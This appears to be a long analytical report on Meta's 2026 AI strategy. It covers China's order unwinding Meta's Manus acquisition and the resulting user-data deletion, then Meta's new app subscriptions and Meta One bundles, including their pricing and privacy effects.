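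Zuckerberg was vaguer about how this would earn money. When Brian Nowak, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked about the largest long-term revenue opportunities from Meta's AI spending, Zuckerberg warned that his answers might be "somewhat unfulfilling", because Meta was only six months into rebuilding its AI work and would release its first new models and products over the coming months. He saw opportunities for both subscriptions and advertising in Meta AI once the assistant reached the scale and depth Meta wanted.

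He then said that neither he nor Li had mentioned Manus in their prepared statements. He described it as a tool that many businesses already paid for, and said Meta would integrate it into its ads and business manager, the software companies use to run their advertising and accounts on Meta's apps. Meta could charge subscription fees for an agent there. The agent could also help businesses run better campaigns, which could lead them to buy more ads. The extra ad sales might well be worth more to Meta than the fees.

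Justin Post of Bank of America asked about income from sources other than ads, such as subscriptions. Zuckerberg replied that Meta was working on them, but that for the next couple of years ads would be "by far, the most important driver of growth". He said that even new products that grew very quickly would take time to become significant compared with the advertising business.

Meta's existing subscription business was small that quarter. The apps brought in $801 million in "other" revenue, and Li said paid messaging on WhatsApp had passed an annual run rate of $2 billion, or about $500 million a quarter. That left roughly $300 million for Meta Verified and everything else in the category, compared with $58.1 billion from advertising.

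Asked whether Meta needed a leading general-purpose model of its own, Zuckerberg said it did, because he expected that other companies would not always make their most advanced models available to everyone. He gave competition and safety as reasons. His answer was relevant to Manus, which still depended mainly on Claude, a competitor's model, though he did not make that connection. Nobody on the call explained which model would run the agent inside Meta's products.

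Chad Heaton, a vice president of finance, came closest to repeating the plan Meta had given TechCrunch. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), held the same day, he said the company would be "looking at subscriptions for high-value AI features" and that Manus would be one of them. He also repeated Meta's plans to sell the existing Manus subscription to many more businesses and to bring the agent to billions of people through Meta's products.

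Thomas Champion, an analyst at Piper Sandler, asked Heaton what made Manus unique. Li answered instead, mostly describing Meta's plans for it. She said Manus's existing business would keep running as it was, while Meta used the technology to improve its AI tools, particularly its agents for businesses. Meta already offered businesses in Mexico and the Philippines an AI assistant that answered customers' questions, and people were having more than a million conversations a week with these assistants. Li wanted the assistants to also help customers get things done within WhatsApp, which is the kind of work Manus had designed its agent to do.

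She also expected Meta to be short of computing capacity for much of 2026, which gave it another reason to limit free use of costly products such as video creation and agents. The executives did not mention Vibes or the coming Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp subscription tests on either call. Li warned investors about legal and regulatory risks in the European Union and the United States but did not mention China, whose commerce ministry was already reviewing the Manus purchase.

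## How China forced Meta to give up Manus, January to September 2026

Ten days after Meta announced that it had bought Manus, China's commerce ministry said it would assess the purchase together with other government departments. The ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, announced this at a press conference on January 8, 2026, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). The ministry listed the rules that might apply, covering export controls, trade in technology, Chinese investment abroad, transfers of data across borders and cross-border mergers. It did not accuse either company of breaking any of them.

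Meta had already closed the deal, so it owned Manus throughout the review and kept combining the two businesses. In December, Manus had reported 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. By April, former Manus employees were working at Meta's Singapore office, according to Quartz (2026).

### The founders' trip to Beijing

In March, Chinese regulators called Xiao Hong, the chief executive of Manus, and Ji Yichao, its chief scientist, to meetings in Beijing. Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that the authorities then barred both men from leaving the country. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* also reported that they were barred from leaving.

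The Wall Street Journal had published a milder account on March 26, reporting that officials advised two executives not to leave for the time being but did not impose a formal exit ban. On April 2 the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the situation, and Chinese regulators did not announce any restriction. The difference between advice and a ban probably mattered little to the founders, since the government giving the advice was also deciding what would happen to their company.

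### The order of April 27

On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning agency, published a one-sentence decision. According to Xinhua's English version, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the NDRC's security review office had decided to "prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. The NDRC gave no reasons. It also did not name Meta, the Associated Press noted in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026).

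Translations of the sentence differ, but the NDRC probably prohibited only this acquisition, not all foreign investment in Manus. The decision's title refers to the "foreign acquisition of the Manus project", and the rest of the sentence deals only with undoing the purchase. However, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) quotes a version that prohibits "foreign investment in Manus", and *China would not let Meta keep Manus* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that regulators had forbidden such investment outright. A ban that broad would also have kept out American venture capital firms.

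Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) called the order a surprise. O’Melveny, an American law firm, said in *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026) that China had never before used its security review rules to undo a completed purchase. Another firm, Morgan Lewis, claimed more narrowly in *The Manus Decision* (2026) that the order was the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

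The order came a few weeks before a planned summit in Beijing between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Several reports mentioned the timing, but any link between the order and the summit is speculation.

### How Chinese law reached a company in Singapore

The NDRC cited only "laws and regulations". Lawyers inferred that it meant China's Foreign Investment Security Review Measures, because the office that issued the decision administers them. The Measures, which took effect in January 2021, let the government examine foreign investments that might affect national security, attach conditions to them or prohibit them.

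A Chinese disputes lawyer, writing for the legal directory Chambers, explained how the NDRC could have applied the Measures to Manus. China's Foreign Investment Law defines foreign investment as investment within China that a foreigner makes "directly or indirectly". The Measures cover purchases of Chinese companies or their assets. They require the parties to notify the government in advance if a foreign buyer will gain control of a business in certain fields, including important information technology, internet services and key technologies. Owning more than half the shares counts as control, as does strong influence over a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

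The company Meta bought was in Singapore, but engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology had developed the early version of Manus, and Xiao still held 28 percent of the Beijing company in early 2025. Manus kept much the same product, technology and key people after it moved to Singapore. Chambers argues that the NDRC therefore treated Manus as one continuing project with Chinese origins, regardless of which company owned it. On that view, an American buyer that took control of the project would be investing indirectly in China. O'Melveny also read the word "project" as a sign that the NDRC was looking beyond the corporate structure.

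The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the investment took place within China, because Manus had closed its Chinese offices in 2025. If the sale also gave Meta control of the Beijing company, the Measures would apply fairly plainly, but in January reporters could not establish whether it did. If Meta never acquired that company, the NDRC must have decided that research done in China, and the people and technology that came out of it, were enough for the Measures to apply. Chambers concedes that the decision does not identify the exact legal link.

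O'Melveny and Chambers both compared the Measures with other laws that the government might have used. None would have served it as well:

| Rules | What the government could do with them | How well they fitted the case |
|---|---|---|
| Technology export controls | Stop the transfer of listed technologies | The relevant AI entry covers only technology designed for Chinese and minority languages |
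| Data transfer rules | Restrict the movement of important or personal data abroad | They give no power over who owns a company |
| Rules on Chinese investment abroad | Require approval if the Beijing company had put money or technology into the Singapore one | They concern the earlier restructuring more than Meta's purchase |
| Merger control | Examine deals that may harm competition | The process is slow, and the regulator needs evidence of harm and must publish its reasoning |
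| Security review | Prohibit a deal and order the parties to undo it | It is quick, and allows neither side to appeal |

A security review has up to three stages, lasting 15, 30 and 60 business days, and the government can extend the last one. Fewer than 80 weekdays passed between the ministry's announcement in January and the order in April. During a review, the parties can change their plans or accept conditions. Chambers infers that Meta or Manus probably tried to negotiate and failed, but the NDRC disclosed nothing about any talks.

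### Beijing's likely reasons

China has not officially explained the order, so the case for it has come from Chinese commentators and lawyers. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published an early defense, *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*. The piece argued that international competition in AI was entering a "white-hot stage", and insisted in its title that China was not prohibiting AI companies from expanding abroad.

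In *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, suggested that the government was worried about losing advanced technology, data and skilled engineers to an American competitor. He also thought the government saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to escape Chinese regulation.

The argument about technology is partly convincing. Manus relied on an American model, and Ji had published many of the team's own methods, but Meta still gained the working code and the people who wrote it, which are worth more than a published description. Zhou's concern about skilled people therefore seems stronger than his concern about algorithms.

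The argument about data is weaker. Zhou writes that Manus reportedly depended on large amounts of data connected to China. But Manus had blocked visitors from China since mid-2025, so most of the data its users had entered by December must have come from outside China. The Chinese version of its browser extension, Monica, may have held more Chinese data.

The order makes most sense as a warning to other founders, who would have had good reason to follow Manus abroad if the government had let such a famous company go. Chambers describes a pattern in which teams build a product using China's relatively cheap engineers, electricity and infrastructure, then move the company abroad and sell it to an American technology giant. Critics call the move "Singapore-washing". Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin saw the case as a turning point that showed China would not tolerate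 companies getting around its rules, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026).

The warning could also have the opposite effect, because founders who want to sell to a foreign buyer now have a reason to leave China before they build anything, or never to start there. O'Melveny expected the order to discourage cross-border deals for AI companies with Chinese origins, wherever they were based.

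### Meta's reply, and the American precedents

A Meta spokesperson said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" and that the company expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry", quoted in MLex's *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns* (2026). Meta had taken the same position in March.

The statement did not specify which country's law applied, which was the central question in the dispute. Nobody had publicly shown that Meta broke American or Singaporean law. But if the Measures applied, Meta should probably have notified the NDRC before closing the deal, and O'Melveny's account implies that it did not.

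Meta's efforts to satisfy American critics may have weakened its case in Beijing. Fortune reported in December that Meta had promised to remove Manus's Chinese owners and end Manus's operations in China. Those promises implied that Manus still had both, and the NDRC needed such connections to claim authority.

The US Treasury Department had also looked beyond Manus's place of registration when it examined Benchmark's investment in 2025. In February 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a brief on the Chinese inquiry, citing media reports that investigators might also look into taxes and the movement of money across borders. Chinese authorities have not confirmed those reports.

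The closest American precedent is the order to sell TikTok's US business. TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, which is also registered in the Cayman Islands, bought the American video app Musical.ly in 2017. Nearly three years later, in August 2020, the US government ordered ByteDance to sell the American business that had grown out of Musical.ly. Like the NDRC, it intervened in a purchase that the companies had completed without its approval.

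American officials had a more obvious basis for acting, since Musical.ly was an American business and TikTok later had about 170 million users in the United States. Congress also published its reasons for a later law that forced a sale, and ByteDance could challenge that law all the way to the Supreme Court, which upheld it in January 2025. The final settlement was milder too, because ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of a new American joint venture, while the NDRC told Meta to give up Manus entirely.

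### Why Meta complied

Stanciuc wrote that Meta did not contest the order. Chinese law gave it no way to do so, because neither officials nor courts can reconsider security review decisions. If an investment has already gone ahead, the Measures require the parties to dispose of the shares or assets by a set date and restore the situation that existed before the investment. Companies that refuse face further regulatory penalties, including marks against their official credit records.

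Such penalties would not deter Meta, whose apps China already blocks. The government had more influence over the people who had sold Manus, because Xiao and Ji were in China and all the founders were Chinese citizens. Much of what Meta had paid for was the team's knowledge. Even if Meta had refused to return the shares, Manus would have been worth much less to it while the chief executive and chief scientist could not safely travel to the office.

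Meta also had advertising income from China to protect. Chinese exporters spend billions of dollars a year advertising to foreign customers on Facebook and Instagram. It is not publicly known whether Chinese officials ever threatened that income, but Meta had more to lose there than the $2 billion it had reportedly paid for Manus.

Meta might have avoided the problem by waiting for Chinese approval before it closed the deal. When the American companies General Electric and Honeywell agreed to merge in 2000, they made European Commission approval a condition of completing the merger. The Commission refused in 2001, and the companies abandoned the plan before they had a combined business to take apart. Chambers recommends such conditions to future buyers, and O'Melveny suggests that some should approach the NDRC voluntarily. Both suggestions would have been awkward for Manus, which was trying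 to show Americans that it was no longer Chinese.

### What Meta and Manus had built together

Meta owned Manus for five months before the separation became visible, and the public saw little of the work they did together. In January, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would build Manus into its advertising software. MarketBeat, an investor website, then speculated that Meta might sell a premium version that included the agent. It is unclear how much of Meta's plan reached advertisers. Once Manus left, Meta itself would have to supply any agent in its advertising software.

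Manus released one notable new product under Meta's ownership. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that in February it launched personal agents inside messaging apps. People could ask an agent to do research, organize data and handle other requests without leaving a chat. The agents appeared on Telegram, which competes with Meta's WhatsApp. This fits Manus's promise in December to keep running its own service, which it continued to do after the NDRC's order.

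Meta employees were using Manus for their own projects, and Meta had to tell them to stop. Because of that instruction, this is the best-documented joint use of the agent.

### The separation begins

At the start of June, Meta cut Manus and its staff off from Meta's internal data systems, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Meta's employees could no longer use Manus for internal projects. Meta told them in a memo to move existing projects to its own systems and not to start new ones on Manus, which it was "sunsetting".

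The memo concerned the use of Manus within Meta, and the public could still subscribe, although some headlines made it sound as though Meta was shutting Manus down. The Information reported that month that Manus had reached an annual revenue run rate of about $500 million, up from $100 million when Meta bought it. If the figures are right, revenue had grown about fivefold in half a year, or fourfold if the June figure also includes charges based on use.

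Meanwhile, the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Bloomberg. That was about half of what Meta had reportedly paid. A week later, The Information described a $2 billion buyback that would include HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent, which had all invested in Manus before the sale, as reported in The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). The founders' $1 billion may have been part of that sum, or an earlier and cheaper proposal.

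In July the Financial Times and Reuters reported that Tencent was in talks to become Manus's largest shareholder. The buyers would pay Meta at least $2 billion, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Become Manus’ Largest Shareholder Amid Beijing’s Order* (2026). Tencent, Meta, Manus and the other investors had not responded to Reuters' questions.

At $2 billion, Meta would have recovered roughly what it had paid but gained nothing from Manus's growth since December. The price was only four times Manus's reported run rate in June, compared with 16 times in December. Meta was in a poor position to ask for more because it had to sell, and the NDRC was very unlikely to accept another American buyer.

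### What happened to users' data

On August 11, the public learned how the separation would work. Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would soon be independent again and would delete the data that "certain users" had generated since December 29, 2025, the day of the acquisition. Those users could download a backup, wait two days and then upload it. Everyone else could keep using Manus as usual.

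The timetable, in Singapore time, was:

| Date | What happened to affected users |
|---|---|
| August 11 | Backups opened, and Manus stopped selling them new subscriptions |
| August 23, 7:59 a.m. | Backups closed |
| August 23, 8:00 a.m., to August 25, 7:59 a.m. | Manus deleted their data and blocked their access |
| August 25, 8:00 a.m. | They could start restoring their data |

The last chance to make a backup was the morning of August 23 in Singapore, or the evening of August 22 in New York. Some news reports gave August 24 as the deadline, which was too late.

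According to Manus' help page *Service Change Overview* (2026), how much a person lost depended on when they had opened their account. People who had joined before the acquisition and had not changed their account details since kept their accounts. They lost only their connections to other services and the tasks they had created or updated under Meta's ownership. If they had subscribed before the acquisition, they also kept their subscription and received an extra month of credits. If they had subscribed later, Manus canceled the subscription, refunded part of the price and gave them free access until the deletion began.

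Newer customers stood to lose more than older ones. Someone who had opened an account in February 2026, for example, would lose the account itself, the subscription and all their work. To get everything back, they had to save one file for the account and another for the tasks, because they could not restore the tasks without the account. Long-standing customers who had changed their email address during those months also fell into this group. If the owner of a team account was in the group, Manus deleted the whole team's account and work, even for members who had joined earlier.

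The deleted material could include websites and slide presentations that the agent had made. Users who had made a backup had no deadline for restoring it, but those who had not could not recover their work. Manus did not say how many users this affected or how much data it deleted. In late August, Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage* confirmed that affected customers were locked out during the deletion.

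Manus said only that it had to comply with "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions". It may have been carrying out the Chinese order, since restoring the earlier situation could mean deleting whatever Manus had collected under Meta. But an order to delete that data would more likely have covered every user, and letting people upload the same files two days later would make little sense.

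Privacy law elsewhere is a better explanation. If users moved the files themselves, Manus did not have to transfer records from a company that belonged to Meta to one with new owners. Manus gave its deadlines in American and Central European time as well as Singapore time, which suggests that many affected users lived in those regions. Manus has not confirmed this explanation.

Data was the easiest part of the merger for the companies to reverse. Meta could return shares and delete files, but its engineers would still know what they had learned from working with the Manus team for five months. Meta's own paid agent, Muse, went on sale in September, though there is no public evidence that Meta used Manus's technology in it.

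### Who owns Manus now

Manus was operating independently again under its founders by September 2, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026), which cited Caixin. Manus said it had finished backing up and restoring data and was operating normally again.

On October 8 its parent company, Butterfly Effect, announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Two investment firms with Chinese roots, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part as existing investors, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. (The figure in the headline is in Singapore dollars.)

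The announcement names five investors but not the size of their stakes, and Butterfly Effect did not publish its valuation. Earlier reports said it was seeking $500 million at a $4 billion valuation, twice what Meta had reportedly paid, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). On those terms, the new money would have bought between 11 and 12.5 percent of the company, depending on whether the valuation included the $500 million. Most of the shares must therefore have changed hands in the buyback from Meta, and the buyers have not published the terms of that deal.

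Tencent is an investor again, but its reported plan to become the largest shareholder is unconfirmed. It did not lead the October round, though it might have bought a larger stake directly from Meta. It is also unclear how much the founders own and whether Benchmark still has a stake.

How much Meta recovered is also unknown. Press reports before the separation described a plan to pay it at least $2 billion, enough to cover the usual estimate of the purchase price, but neither company has announced the final payment. The October funding round raised only about a quarter of the $2 billion, so it could not have financed a payment of that size alone.

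In June The Information reported that Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could prepare it to sell shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Chinese technology companies have traditionally listed in Hong Kong through holding companies registered abroad. The law firm Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) explains that China's securities regulator has been tightening its rules on that arrangement. A company incorporated in China might therefore find it easier to get approval. A person familiar with the plans told Reuters in October that Manus would not begin the process before 2027.

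The company plans to hire both in China and abroad, a year after it laid off most of its Chinese staff. It has also released an app called Cue, which gives agents their own phone numbers and digital wallets. An agent could find a hotel room and pay for it, within a budget the user sets.

Under new owners, Manus could again have trouble getting access to American AI models and advanced chips. It had solved that problem by moving to Singapore, as eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* points out. If Chinese investors now hold more than half of Manus, it could lose access to Claude under Anthropic's ownership rule. Manus could probably keep operating with Chinese models, which have improved a great deal since 2025 but are still some months behind the best American ones.

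## The app subscriptions from the first tests to Meta One, 2026

In March 2026, while Chinese regulators were still reviewing the Manus purchase, Meta began testing the first of the subscriptions it had promised in January, for Instagram in a few countries. On May 27 it launched single-app plans for Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp worldwide. On September 15 it began launching Meta One worldwide, which combines those plans with more use of Meta's AI.

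### The spring tests

In late March, people in the Philippines and Mexico saw an offer for a subscription called Instagram Plus, and the social media consultant Matt Navarra shared screenshots of it. Meta confirmed that it was testing the plan in "a few countries" but did not name them, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing an Instagram Plus subscription service with exclusive features*. 9to5Mac (2026) also listed Japan.

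The plan cost 65 pesos (about $1.07) a month in the Philippines, 39 pesos (about $2.15) in Mexico and 319 yen (about $2) in Japan, according to Particle.news' *Meta Confirms Tests of 'Instagram Plus' With Anonymous Story Views*. Tech Edition's *Instagram tests paid Plus tier with exclusive story features* reported that new subscribers got the first month free.

All the main features concerned Stories. Subscribers could keep a Story up for 48 hours instead of 24, highlight one Story a week and create as many audience lists as they liked. They could search a Story's list of viewers, see how many people had rewatched it, and react to other people's Stories with an animated "super heart". They could also view someone's Story without appearing on its list of viewers.

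A Meta spokesperson told Navarra that the company hoped "to understand what's most valuable to people in a premium feature set", according to Android Authority. Meta kept all these features for the worldwide launch two months later.

### The three Plus plans

Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, announced the launch in a video on May 27. Tolomia (2026) wrote in *Meta launches paid tiers for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp* that Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus would cost $3.99 a month and WhatsApp Plus $2.99. The $3.99 price matched that of Snapchat+ and was nearly twice what Meta had charged in Mexico. Fox Business' *Meta rolls out paid subscription plans for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp* said Meta expected to begin the global rollout in the coming weeks.

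Instagram Plus gained some features for profiles and ordinary posts. Tech Times' *Meta Rolls Out Instagram Plus Subscription to Global Users* (2026) lists a custom app icon, a custom font for the user's bio, up to six pinned posts, and a way to add a post to a profile without showing it in followers' feeds. (The article misstates the price of WhatsApp Plus as $3.99.)

Facebook Plus offered similar Story tools, animated reactions and ways to personalize a profile. WhatsApp Plus mostly changed how the app looked and sounded, with themes, ringtones and premium stickers, but it also let subscribers pin more chats to the top of the screen. None of the three plans included more AI use, which Meta reserved for its bundles. Molla pointed out in *Meta is supercharging its subscription businesses* that subscribers still saw ads.

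Four of the five Instagram features that Alessandro Paluzzi had reported in January reached the public in some form: unlimited audience lists, unseen viewing, a stronger kind of "like" and a searchable viewer list. The fifth, a list of accounts that do not follow the user back, was missing from the launch, and Meta did not explain why. Such a list might have led subscribers to unfollow people, which would be unlikely to help a social network.

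Meta called Instagram Plus an "optional upgrade" and assured free users that the app they knew would not change. That was true of app icons and fonts, which affect only the subscriber, but less true of Story Spotlight, which takes attention from other people's Stories by giving a subscriber's Story priority with followers. Unseen viewing affected free users more directly.

### Watching a Story without being seen

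Instagram Plus subscribers can preview a Story without their names appearing on its viewer list. Meta clarified that a preview shows only part of the Story, according to Tech Edition; early reports had described the feature simply as watching a Story in secret. The feature remained after the tests, and Shopifreaks' *Meta launches Plus subscription plans for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp* (2026) described the plans sold in May as letting people preview a Story "without showing up as a viewer".

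The limit to part of a Story may matter little in practice. A glimpse of a single photo could show where someone is and who is with them, though a few seconds of a long video would reveal less.

The feature gives subscribers some privacy if they want to look at a former colleague's Story without seeming overly interested, or check what a competitor is advertising. BGR's *Instagram Finally Found A Premium Feature You Might Want* acknowledged this use but called the feature "somewhat creepy" because it could also make stalking easier. 9to5Mac called it sneaky, and also found it creepy to search a Story's viewer list for a particular account.

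Previews make the viewer list less reliable for the person who posted the Story. Suppose a woman checks her list after a breakup to see whether her ex still watches her Stories. Before Instagram Plus, his absence from the list was fairly good evidence that he had not watched from his own account. Now he may have previewed every Story. She can still block him or limit who sees her Stories, but she has to decide whether to do so without knowing if he is watching. Nothing in Meta's descriptions suggests that previews give subscribers access to Stories they could not otherwise open.

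Paying for Instagram Plus would not solve her problem. She could search her viewer list for his name, but it would not be there if he had used a preview. Meta is therefore selling posters better tools for studying their viewers, but it also sells viewers a way to avoid those tools, so the search becomes less useful as more people use previews.

The viewer list was already incomplete, because some people used outside services to stay off it. But a feature inside Instagram is easier to use and will probably attract more people.

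WhatsApp handles a similar conflict more fairly. Users who turn off read receipts, which show when they have read a message, can no longer see other people's. Instagram Plus subscribers, by contrast, can hide from other people's viewer lists and keep full use of their own. Meta's comments about finding out what people value explain why it tested the feature, but they do not address the objection on behalf of the people being watched.

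### The first Meta One tests

Meta also introduced the name Meta One on May 27. Gleit said Meta eventually wanted it to be "the one place that brings our subscriptions together across all of our apps". At first, the name mainly covered four plans that Meta was testing or about to test.

Two plans were for individuals: Meta One Plus cost $7.99 a month, and Meta One Premium cost $19.99. Meta planned to start testing them in June in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia. Both included the three Plus plans for Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, more image and video generation, and more use of Thinking mode, in which Meta AI spends longer on difficult questions before answering. Premium subscribers could use Thinking mode more than Plus subscribers could, although BGR's *Here's What You Actually Get For Your Money With A Meta One* presented deeper thinking as an addition in Premium.

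The other two, Essential at $14.99 a month and Advanced at $49.99, were for creators and businesses. Meta tested them in markets including Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Thailand and Bangladesh. Digital Watch's *Meta turns to subscriptions amid growing AI infrastructure costs* noted that some of the coming tests would be outside the European Union.

During the tests, Meta also tried charging for Conversation Focus, a feature of its smart glasses that makes the voice of the person in front of the wearer louder. Free users would get 3 hours of it and Premium subscribers 15, according to UploadVR's *Subscription Now Required For Longer Access To Some Meta Glasses Features*.

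The decision caused an outcry. Until then, all the software built into the glasses had been free. Conversation Focus runs on the glasses, so an extra hour of it costs Meta almost nothing, whereas an extra video uses Meta's servers. UploadVR suggested that Meta might be trying to recover its research costs or testing the public's reaction. Meta may have reconsidered. In September it still described the glasses as a future addition to Meta One, and in late November its list of Premium benefits did not mention Conversation Focus.

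### The launch on September 15

By September Meta had renamed its $7.99 plan from Meta One Plus to Core. It gave no widely reported reason, but the old name was easy to confuse with Instagram Plus, Facebook Plus and WhatsApp Plus, all of which the plan included. Meta also added two more expensive business plans, Expert and Max. *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* (Bell, 2026) gives the full price range as $2.99 to $499 a month.

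The table shows each plan's US price and the benefits Meta listed in the autumn. Each business plan also includes the benefits of the one above it.

| Plan | Price a month | Main features | AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | Themes, icons, stickers, more pinned chats, scheduled backups | No extra |
| Instagram Plus | $3.99 | Story previews, 48-hour Stories, audience lists, viewer search, custom fonts | No extra |
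| Facebook Plus | $3.99 | Story tools, super reactions, custom icons, more data on Reels | No extra |
| Core | $7.99 | All three Plus plans | More images and videos |
| Premium | $19.99 | All three Plus plans | A larger allowance than Core |
| Essential | $14.99 | All three Plus plans, verified badge, protection from impostors, 3 TB of storage | More images and videos, or more automatic replies to customers |
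| Advanced | $49.99 (test price) | Better placement in search, links in 4 Instagram posts a month, 1 support chat a month, 6 TB | More than Essential |
| Expert | Between Advanced and Max | Links in 8 Instagram posts, 5 support chats, 15 TB | More than Advanced |
| Max | $499 | Links in 12 Instagram posts, unlimited support chats, 30 TB | The largest allowance |

Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026) reported that Meta again said the core functions of its apps and basic use of Meta AI would stay free. The company sells its agent, Muse, at separate prices.

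Many people who responded online were hostile. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, drew angry replies when he promoted the plans, according to *Social media users hit back at Instagram's Adam Mosseri after he promotes* (Combs, 2026). One user quoted in TechRadar's *Meta wants you to pay for more AI* jokingly asked whether Meta would pay them instead, in return for getting no AI at all. Replies to a promotional post are a poor guide to what people will buy, since those who like an offer have less reason to comment. But no Meta One plan is advertised as removing AI features, and none removes ads.

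### What the prices encourage people to buy

In the United States, Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus cost $3.99 a month each and WhatsApp Plus costs $2.99, for a total of $10.97. Core includes all three plans and extra AI use for $7.99, or 27 percent less. That is one cent more than Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus together.

Instagram Plus and WhatsApp Plus would cost $6.98 if bought separately, $1.01 less than the Core bundle. Only people who want a single app save much by avoiding the bundle. Core costs twice as much as Instagram Plus, for example.

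Bundles can raise revenue despite their discount. Suppose a user would pay at most $4.50 for Instagram Plus, $3 for Facebook Plus and $2 for WhatsApp Plus. If Meta sold the plans only separately, she would buy only Instagram Plus, for $3.99. The Core bundle is worth $9.50 to her even if she never uses the AI, so she buys it for $7.99. Giving one more person access to themes and animated reactions costs Meta very little, so most of the additional $4 is profit.

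Meta loses $2.98 on each customer who would otherwise have bought all three plans, but gains $4.00 on each who moves from Instagram Plus to Core. Three customers who move up ($12.00) therefore cover the discount for four who would have bought everything ($11.92). These figures leave out app-store commissions and the cost of the AI. Few people probably care enough about extra features in all three apps to buy each plan separately, so Meta is likely to gain more from the bundle than it gives up.

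The prices also discourage people from cutting back. A Core subscriber who stops using Facebook would save only $1.01 a month by switching to the separate Instagram and WhatsApp plans, and would lose the extra AI use.

Core also introduces paid AI to people who may have subscribed for the app features. Someone who was going to buy Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus anyway gets Core's AI allowance almost free. Meta can afford that only if the allowance is small or many subscribers leave most of it unused. Premium adds no further app features, so its extra $12 over Core pays only for more AI use.

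Molla compared the $7.99 plan with OpenAI's $8 ChatGPT Go plan, and the Premium plan with the standard $20 plans from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. She argued that Meta was counting on casual users to prefer a bundle inside apps they already used. That seems plausible for people who want to make pictures and videos to post on Instagram, but a bundle that includes WhatsApp stickers gives people who want an AI system for work less reason to care.

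### Paying for AI, and what happened to the Vibes plan

Meta gives free users a daily limit on its more demanding AI features and gives subscribers a monthly allowance. Free users who reach their limit can subscribe or wait for it to reset. According to Meta's rules from the test phase, subscribers who use up their allowance have to wait until their next billing date. Each subscriber has one allowance for all their linked profiles, and they cannot carry any unused part into the next month or give it to someone else.

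Meta describes the allowances only in relative terms. Core offers "more" AI use, Premium "expanded" use and Max the "maximum". Customers cannot tell how many videos they will get for their money. Manus at least published the number of credits in each plan and examples of how many credits tasks had used. Meta's vaguer terms let it change how much a subscription includes without changing the price.

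The allowance covers making and editing images and videos. *‘Meta One’ Subscriptions Launched for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp* (Qureshi, 2026) lists Meta AI's image and video generators and Restyle, Instagram's AI editing tool, among the features that subscribers can use more. These tools run on models called Muse, which is also the name of Meta's agent.

Thinking mode had been one of the main attractions of the test plans. By December 4, Meta no longer mentioned it among the benefits of Core, and its descriptions of Premium now mentioned only images and videos. Meta presents these as examples, so subscribers may still get more use of Thinking mode.

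In January, Meta planned to let people make a certain number of videos in Vibes each month for free and to charge for more. The Meta One plans include no separate Vibes subscription and do not mention Vibes by name. Meta instead made video generation part of the general AI allowance. People can still make some videos for free and pay to make more, but the free limit is daily rather than monthly, and the paid plans cover several apps. None of the plans charges for watching Vibes.

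A daily limit suits Meta better than a monthly one in some ways, because it gives people a reason to come back each day and spares Meta's servers some sudden peaks in demand. Someone given 30 free videos a month instead of one a day could make them all in one evening and then have no reason to return for weeks. These numbers are only an illustration, as Meta has not said how many free videos it allows. The daily limit may be more frustrating for people who make videos only occasionally but want to try many versions at once, and they are the most likely to need a subscription.

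By including Vibes in Core, Meta also avoided selling a subscription to a single, fairly new product. A Vibes plan would have had to attract people willing to pay for AI videos alone, while Core can also attract people who mainly want Instagram features and might occasionally make a video.

### Creators, businesses and Meta Verified

The business plans include visibility and convenience features as well as AI. Instagram does not normally make web addresses in post captions clickable, but Advanced subscribers can add clickable links to four posts a month, Expert subscribers to eight and Max subscribers to twelve. According to Meta, Advanced also lets four other people manage an Instagram account without the owner sharing the password, while Max allows thirty. Max subscribers can speak to a Meta adviser about their content every six months.

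For businesses, the AI allowance covers more replies from Meta Business Agent, which answers customers' messages at any hour. Molla wrote that Meta had designed it to recommend products, book appointments and complete sales, and that a million businesses were already using it on WhatsApp and Messenger. A shop could save far more than the subscription fee if the agent meant it needed fewer staff to answer messages.

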